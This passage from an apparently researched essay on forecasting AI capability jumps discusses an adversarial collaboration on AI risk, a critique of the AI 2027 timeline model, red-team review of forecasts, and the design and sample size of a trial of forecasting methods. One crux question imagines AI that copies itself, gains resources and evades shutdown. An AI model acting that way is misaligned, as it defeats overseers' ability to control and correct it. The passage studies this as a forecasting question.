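The tournament may have turned out as it did because people had not engaged deeply enough, so the institute tried an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents agree on what evidence would bring them closer together. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI worked together for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Most of the concerned group were AI safety researchers or generalists who knew the field. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of the concerned group.

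The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the exercise and the concerned group 31. They argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each person had a call with someone from the other side in which they had to summarise each other's views. By the end, both groups could describe their opponents' arguments well. Yet the sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 (extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers) rose only from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Six of the 11 concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of those six credited growing government and public attention to AI rather than the sceptics' arguments.

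The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their forecasts the most. A good crux is informative, and each answer is reasonably likely. Suppose someone puts the risk at 20 percent and sees a 35 percent chance that AI will learn to copy itself and avoid shutdown. They would raise their estimate to 28 percent if it does and lower it to 15.7 percent if it doesn't, an average change of 5.6 percentage points. Rosenberg and colleagues used a logarithmic version of this measure because they thought a change from 0.1 to 0.2 percent often matters more than one from 15 to 18 percent.

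The groups and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas and forecast the 33 best. These are some of the median answers:

| Event by 2030 | Chance of event (concerned / sceptics) | Risk by 2100 if it happens (concerned / sceptics) |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.1% |
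| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 1% |
| AI solves new mathematical problems | 10% / 20% | 20% / 0.12% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% / 10% | 25% / 0.1% |

The evaluators' finding was the best crux for bringing the groups together, but its expected effect was to narrow the gap by only about 5 percent, from 22.7 points to 21.5. Sceptics would become ten times as worried if evaluators made the finding, but they gave that only a 1 percent chance. Each group's most informative question was whether people on its own side would change their minds.

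The mathematics question is the most interesting one for capability jumps. Both groups thought it unlikely by 2030, but AI has already solved many open problems. Depending on the question's exact terms, this looks like a jump that eight weeks of careful argument did not help anyone expect. Expecting it would not have changed either group's view of the risk much. The groups agreed surprisingly well about long-run capabilities, giving 88 and 90 percent chances that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant work, and they disagreed mostly about what would happen afterwards.

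That makes the project a poor test of whether debate improves capability forecasts. Scientists who work with their opponents on questions an experiment can settle seem to do a little better. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* found that about 34 percent of these scientists described a change of belief, 24 percent described none, and most of the others said it was complicated.

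### titotal's review of the AI 2027 model

Outside reviewers can test a model's assumptions without sharing its makers' other views. RAND's researchers have called for independent stress-testing of AI forecasts. In June 2025, *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) provided a detailed example by examining the roughly 300 lines of code behind the AI Futures Project's first forecasts. titotal is the pen name of a computational physicist who claims no special expertise in AI. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, checked the article for errors before publication.

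Much of the critique concerns how the model extended AI time horizons. In some of its runs, each doubling took 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes D months, then n doublings take

D × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 10D × (1 − 0.9ⁿ).

This total can never exceed 10D, however large n becomes. If the first doubling takes five months (a figure chosen for illustration), the time horizon becomes infinite after 50 months. The starting point therefore matters much less than one would expect:

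| Time to reach a horizon of 128 hours | Starting from 1 hour | Starting from about 1 minute |
|---|---|---|
| Every doubling takes 5 months | 35 months | 65 months |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | 26 months | 37 months |

A 64-fold difference in what AI can do today changes the forecast date by two and a half years if the doubling time is constant, and by 11 months if it shrinks with each doubling. The date depends mostly on which curve is assumed, and titotal thought the forecasters had not justified their choice. The forecasters had also fixed the shrinkage at 10 percent without allowing for uncertainty in that figure.

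The review found problems that a quicker look had missed. *The practical value of flawed models* reports that its writer had already experimented with the code and set the probability of the accelerating curve to about zero because it seemed suspicious, but had not noticed how strange the curve was or caught several other problems. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomes the substance of titotal's critique but argues that it sometimes demands too close a fit to past data. It also objects to the word "bad" in the critique's title. The wording matters because reviewers need forecasters to keep answering their questions.

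Lifland released an updated model on June 8, before the critique appeared. titotal thought it dealt with some of the objections but most still stood. The group made further corrections over the following months, and by November 2025 Lifland's median date was four years later than it had been in April. It is hard to tell how much of this was due to titotal, since other evidence also supported a later date.

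Progress was behind the scenario at the end of 2025, which seemed to support the critique. The evidence shifted back towards the scenario in 2026, when progress sped up much as the disputed curve had assumed.

But we can't yet tell from the time horizons whether the curve was right. Starting from one hour in March 2025, if the first doubling takes five months and each later one is shorter than the last, the horizon reaches about 29 hours by November 2026. With a steady doubling time of 4.2 months, it reaches 27 hours, and the change of tasks creates far more uncertainty than that two-hour difference. By November 2027 the two curves will be much further apart, at about 830 and 196 hours. For now, it is quite possible that the forecasters' dates were roughly right and that titotal was also right that their model did not justify them.

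### Critics who push in one direction

If the dates were roughly right, criticism may have helped make Lifland's forecast worse for a year. This is a serious objection to red-teaming in general. People usually ask for a red team because they dislike an estimate, and they can choose critics who will move it the way they want. The advisory board thought the agencies were underestimating the Soviet Union, and Team B agreed. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, officials who found the agencies' threat assessments too cautious set up a team modelled on Team B to look for links between terrorist groups and their sponsors.

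An AI company could do the same in reverse by hiring reviewers who always find that its products are less capable than people fear. Even honest critics may lean one way, because a surprising forecast is easier to attack than an unsurprising one. Forecasts of little change seldom get a review as thorough as titotal's.

A red team's findings are best treated like any other warning indicator, which is weak evidence if it often appears without a jump. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a forecaster gives a capability jump a 10 percent chance and a red team reports that this is much too low. If the team would say so before 90 percent of jumps, but also 75 percent of the time when no jump was coming, its report should raise the forecast only to about 12 percent, even if the team turns out to be right.

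Estimating those rates requires a record of forecasts and outcomes. A red team could give its own probability on the same question before the original forecasters reply, and the organisation could record the forecast before and after the criticism. When a red team persuades forecasters to move from 10 to 30 percent, their Brier score improves by 0.32 if the event happens and worsens by 0.08 if it doesn't. Over many such cases, the criticism improves the average score if more than one in five of the events happen. A red team that pushes in only one direction can therefore improve the score if the original forecasters are biased the other way.

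*Long range subjective probability* (2016) proposes something similar for rival schools of thought, which would negotiate bets in advance and stake their reputations on them. A review like titotal's would be harder to score, since showing that an assumption is unjustified is not a forecast. But a reviewer could rerun the model with the assumption they prefer and publish the resulting date. An organisation could also commission two reviews, one from people who think the estimate is too high and one from people who think it is too low, and see which finds more problems.

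Scores can still come too late to affect decisions. Nobody could fully check Team B's figure of 500 bombers until 1984, when the American military build-up was well under way. A red team should therefore also forecast something that can be checked within months. Team B could have forecast how many bombers the Soviets would build in the next year, and an AI red team could forecast what time horizon METR will report for the next public model.

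## How the question could be tested directly

Nobody appears to have run a trial that randomly assigned people to tradecraft methods and scored their forecasts of AI capabilities. A few studies are similar, but they compare other methods, measure something other than accuracy, or cover other topics.

### Trials on technology questions

IARPA paid for the largest public effort to forecast technology. Its *Forecasting Science & Technology (ForeST)* describes a programme that ran from 2013 to 2015 and supported a prediction market called SciCast. More than 10,000 people signed up, and they could trade on over 700 questions, such as when somebody would demonstrate a working graphene antenna. According to IARPA, independent testers found that SciCast beat existing accuracy benchmarks by "up to 40%". That figure is the best case, and it compares a market with other sources of forecasts, so it can't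 show whether the traders would have done better with a key assumptions check.

SciCast's own experiments tested rewards. For four weeks, users could win a badge on Wednesdays, a $25 gift card on Fridays and both on Tuesdays, according to *SciCast Pays Out Big!*. Laskey, Hanson and colleagues (2015) report in *SciCast* that small payments caused dramatic spikes in activity and that badges had little effect. More activity does not necessarily mean better forecasts, and the team later began testing prizes for accuracy.

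Two other IARPA programmes dealt more directly with tradecraft. In one, CREATE, researchers built online platforms where groups of analysts could use SATs together. *Improving analytic reasoning via crowdsourcing and structured analytic techniques* describes a large study in which professional analysts used one of these platforms and a new SAT called Contending Analyses. The researchers tested whether the analysts' reports were better reasoned than those they wrote with their usual tools, not whether their forecasts were more accurate.

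The other programme, FOCUS, studied claims about what would have happened in different circumstances. IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* gives the example of a review of an intelligence failure which concludes that analysts would have avoided it if they had double-checked their assumptions or considered more hypotheses. Such reviews often reach this conclusion, but nobody can re-run history to check it. IARPA therefore had hundreds of people predict outcomes in complex simulations. The programme tested ways of drawing lessons from the past and did not cover AI capability.

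Studies that concern AI have not compared forecasting methods. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed eight experts and ten superforecasters. Zhong and colleagues gave language models structured analytic techniques and included 218 cases from machine-learning papers, but they rated hypotheses rather than scoring forecasts. Schoenegger and colleagues measured how instructions such as a premortem affect accuracy, but their forecasters were language models from 2024 answering questions about general events.

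### A trial with four groups

Mandel, who thought the comparison between the intelligence agencies' prediction market and written reports was flawed, proposed a cleaner one. Analysts working conventionally would answer the same questions as the market, and some of them would use ICD 203's terms while others used numbers. A trial for AI could randomly assign forecasters to four groups:

- **No method:** They work however they like.
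- **SAT:** They check their key assumptions and list indicators before giving a probability.
- **Tournament training:** They first take a 45-minute course in probability like the Good Judgment Project's.
- **Red-team review:** A critic attacks their draft forecast, and they reply and revise it.

A key assumptions check is a better candidate than ACH, which did poorly in experiments and is meant mainly for questions about the present.

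All four groups should answer the same questions from the same file of evidence and spend the same total time on them, including the critic's time. If a forecaster works for 20 minutes and a critic for 10, forecasters without a critic should get 30 minutes per question. Otherwise, the red-team group might do better because more work went into its forecasts. Everyone should also revise each forecast once, since a second look may help even without a critic. The groups that don't take the course could spend those 45 minutes on reading that teaches no method.

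Some participants will ignore the method they are given, as many of the analysts assigned to use ACH did. The researchers should still count them in their assigned group, because an organisation that adopts a method will also have people who ignore it.

The researchers should also publish their analysis plan before they start, because if they can choose their sample afterwards, they could report either a benefit or no benefit. Mellers and colleagues found that the Good Judgment Project's randomly assigned training improved accuracy in the tournament. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) compared 214 trained newcomers with 199 untrained ones from the same project, and found that the training changed how people explained their forecasts but did not significantly improve their accuracy. The smaller sample could easily have missed a benefit.

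If an AI company cooperated, the trial could also test whether a lack of data is the main limit on forecasters' accuracy. Half of each group, chosen at random, would see the company's unpublished test results. If those results improved forecasts much more than any method did, money would be better spent on access to such results than on training forecasters.

Finally, the test should compare every group with a simple formula that extends the trend. For example, METR's 3.6-month doubling time gives a time horizon of 86 hours in late May 2027. Suppose past forecasts of this kind have typically missed by 0.7 doublings (an invented figure). If the errors follow a normal distribution, the formula would give a 25 percent chance of reaching 120 hours, which is 0.48 doublings above the trend. A method that can't beat this formula is probably not worth an analyst's time. The participants in the 2022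 persuasion tournament did not beat simple rules of this kind.

The researchers can also use the formula to define the jumps. Before anyone forecasts, they would label any outcome a possible jump if the formula gives it less than a 20 percent chance. They would then report separate scores for the questions about possible jumps and for the rest.

### Charging for false alarms

It is tempting to look only at the jumps that happened and ask which group gave them the highest probabilities. But a group could win that contest by predicting a jump every time. Suppose that 10 of 100 possible jumps occur. One forecaster says 10 percent on every question and another says 60 percent:

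| Average Brier score | Always says 10% | Always says 60% |
|---|---|---|
| On the 10 jumps that happened | 0.81 | 0.16 |
| On all 100 questions | 0.09 | 0.34 |

The second forecaster seems far better if we look only at the jumps, but is far worse overall. Neither can tell which jumps are coming.

The Brier score penalizes a miss and a false alarm of the same size equally, but a government may care much more about one than the other. The government could therefore assign a different loss to each. In the next example, which uses invented numbers, preparing for a jump carries a loss of 1 unit whether or not the jump comes, and being caught unprepared carries a loss of 8.

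| Policy | Jumps it warns of | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never warn | 0 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 80 |
| Always warn | 10 of 10 | 90 of 90 | 100 |
| Warn selectively | 6 of 10 | 15 of 90 | 53 |

Selective warnings are clearly the best policy with these loss values. But if being caught unprepared counts as a loss of 20 units, selective warnings produce a total loss of 101, compared with 100 for always warning. The organisation therefore has to agree on the loss values before it sees the results. It should also record how early each warning came, since a warning the day before a model's release is of little use. IARPA's *Anticipatory Intelligence* lists lead time, false positives and false negatives among the measures for its forecasting programmes.

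### How many questions the trial needs

To compare two groups, researchers can subtract one group's Brier score from the other's on each question and average the differences. The number of independent questions they need is roughly

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × s / d)²

where d is the average difference they want to detect and s is the standard deviation of the differences. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5 percent significance test, and the 0.84 gives the trial 80 percent power, which means an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it exists.

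For example, if d is 0.02 and s is 0.15, the trial needs (2.8 × 7.5)², or 441 questions. A difference of 0.02 is a reasonable target because, in the middle weeks of the Good Judgment Project's questions, training improved the scores of people working alone by 0.015, and teamwork improved the scores of untrained people by 0.035.

The standard deviation is harder to guess. For Schoenegger and colleagues' language models, it ranged from 0.07 to 0.17, depending on the instruction. Mandel's figures for the prediction market and the readings of intelligence reports imply about 0.31, which would raise the requirement to nearly 1,900 questions. Averaging several people's forecasts within each group should reduce the standard deviation. The estimate of 441 questions covers only one comparison. Comparing three methods with no method raises it to about 590, after a standard correction for multiple tests.

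The largest problem is that one strong new model can settle many AI questions at once, so a group that expected the model will do well on all of them. For groups of m questions whose score differences have a correlation of r, the trial needs 1 + (m − 1)r times as many questions. With 20 questions per group and an illustrative correlation of 0.2, that is 4.8 times as many, or about 2,100. The table shows how the total changes with the size of the groups:

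| Questions that share a cause | Total questions | Separate causes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 441 | 441 |
| 5 | 794 | 159 |
| 20 | 2,117 | 106 |
| 100 | 9,173 | 92 |

The researchers need at least about 88 causes, however many questions they write about each, because at this correlation a group of questions about one cause is worth at most five independent questions. If the causes are major model releases, and there are 30 a year (another invented figure), collecting 106 of them would take three and a half years.

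A large number of questions can therefore be misleading. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) draws 14,103 forecasting questions from 39 papers. If each paper supplied the same number of questions, and questions from the same paper had a correlation of 0.2, they would provide about as much information as 193 independent questions. Ignoring such correlation can also change a result. Schoenegger and colleagues found that three of their instructions significantly improved accuracy when they treated every forecast as independent, but that none did once they accounted for four models answering the same 100 questions.

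Finding enough people should be easier. If forecasters' average scores have a standard deviation of 0.06 (also invented), each comparison needs about 140 people per group, or 560 across the four groups. Each person could answer 60 questions in 30 hours. With three people from each group answering each question, they could cover about 2,800 questions, enough for three comparisons with 20 questions per cause.

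Past experiments have had many participants but far fewer questions. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to prediction markets or polls on 261 events. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) compared two kinds of market with over 1,300 people and 147 questions. Under the assumptions above, and if the questions were independent, 261 questions could reliably detect a difference as small as 0.026, and 147 could detect one as small as 0.035. The 38 questions scored in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* could detect only differences of at least 0.068, more than three times the target.

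When a test has few questions, a single unusual one can also change the result. *AI-augmented predictions* studied people who forecast with the help of a language model. Removing one outlying question revealed a gap between two assistants. The one designed to forecast well improved accuracy by 41 percent, and the deliberately noisy one improved it by 29 percent.

The trial would also need enough questions about possible jumps to analyze them separately. If the true chance of each jump is 10 percent, researchers would need about 441 independent questions to distinguish a group that forecasts 10 percent from one that forecasts 2 percent with 80 percent power. Jumps would occur in only about 44 of those questions. A logarithmic score would reduce the number of questions needed to about 285, but researchers would have to forbid forecasts of 0 and 100 percent, since a single wrong one would make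 the average score infinite. If only a quarter of the trial's questions concern possible jumps, the trial would need four times as many questions overall.

### Ways to get more questions

Asking about many small benchmarks is the most obvious remedy, but it would help less than asking about tasks that depend on different things, such as robotics, drug discovery and chip design. AI systems can now write and resolve benchmark questions cheaply, but the same few models would be tested on all of them. A hundred benchmarks in mathematics, coding and hacking would therefore add many questions but few separate causes behind the results. Success in the more varied tasks, however, may depend on much besides a model's ability.

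**Short deadlines** provide answers sooner, and Sarma and colleagues recommend supporting tournaments on intermediate AI milestones. But a jump is less likely within a short period. An event with a steady 10 percent chance per year has only a 0.9 percent chance in any one month, so it would take about 5,000 monthly questions to produce 44 jumps. The Forecasting Research Institute also considers it an open question whether short-run accuracy is correlated with medium-run accuracy.

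Another option is **re-forecasting past questions**, whose answers are already available. Hindsight would be a problem for human forecasters, because anyone who follows AI closely enough to join the trial already knows that AI won Olympiad gold in 2025. People who don't know this would be easier to test, but officials don't read forecasts from such people.

AI forecasters have a similar problem, because their training data may contain the answers. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) explains that telling a model to ignore everything after a certain date does not work, because models cannot reliably tell when they learned something. Researchers can instead use a model whose training ended before the events being forecast, as Schoenegger and colleagues did. But by the time enough questions have resolved, that model will be well behind the best ones, and a method that helps it may not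 help newer ones.

Even an old model can get hints from its search results. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a search limited to earlier dates that returned an article on how the Electoral College works, which was relevant to the query only because of the events of January 6, 2021. The choice of questions can also reveal the answer. If a company shuts down, later news stories will hardly mention it, so someone who writes questions from those stories will ask mostly about companies that survived. Similarly, someone today may write a question about an obscure AI test from 2024 only because a model later did surprisingly well on it.

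These problems have probably affected published results. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes an AI system that did well on 177 past questions, but an informal check on other questions did not reproduce the result. One safeguard would be to use old test results that a company never published, because neither people nor models could have seen them. The company would have to hand over all its results for the period, because otherwise it could choose the ones that suited it.

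Researchers could also create jumps in a simulated world. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations compete. Forecasters read a report on the game at turn 60 and predict, for example, how many cities a civilisation will have at turn 240. The game then continues, so researchers learn the outcomes immediately. They can also run the same game many times to estimate an event's true probability, and generate as many rare shocks as they need.

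Lee and colleagues' 4,655 yes-or-no questions come from only 11 games. If questions from the same game had a correlation of 0.2, the full set would provide no more information than 55 independent questions, but more games are easy to generate. It is harder to know whether the results would apply to forecasts about AI. Lee and colleagues warn that skill at a simplified game with fixed rules may not transfer to a world with adaptive, human-like opponents. In their small pilot, ten people's combined forecasts on 24 questions did little better than spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers.

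A trial could sensibly start by testing many methods on AI forecasters in simulated games, where failures do little harm, and then test the best few on live questions about AI. The live questions would accumulate slowly. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes a four-month Metaculus contest in which AI would get about 17 questions if they were split equally among topics. At that rate, collecting 441 would take more than eight years, so a trial would need its own supply of AI questions. The final stage would also need human forecasters, because a method that helps a language model may not help a person.
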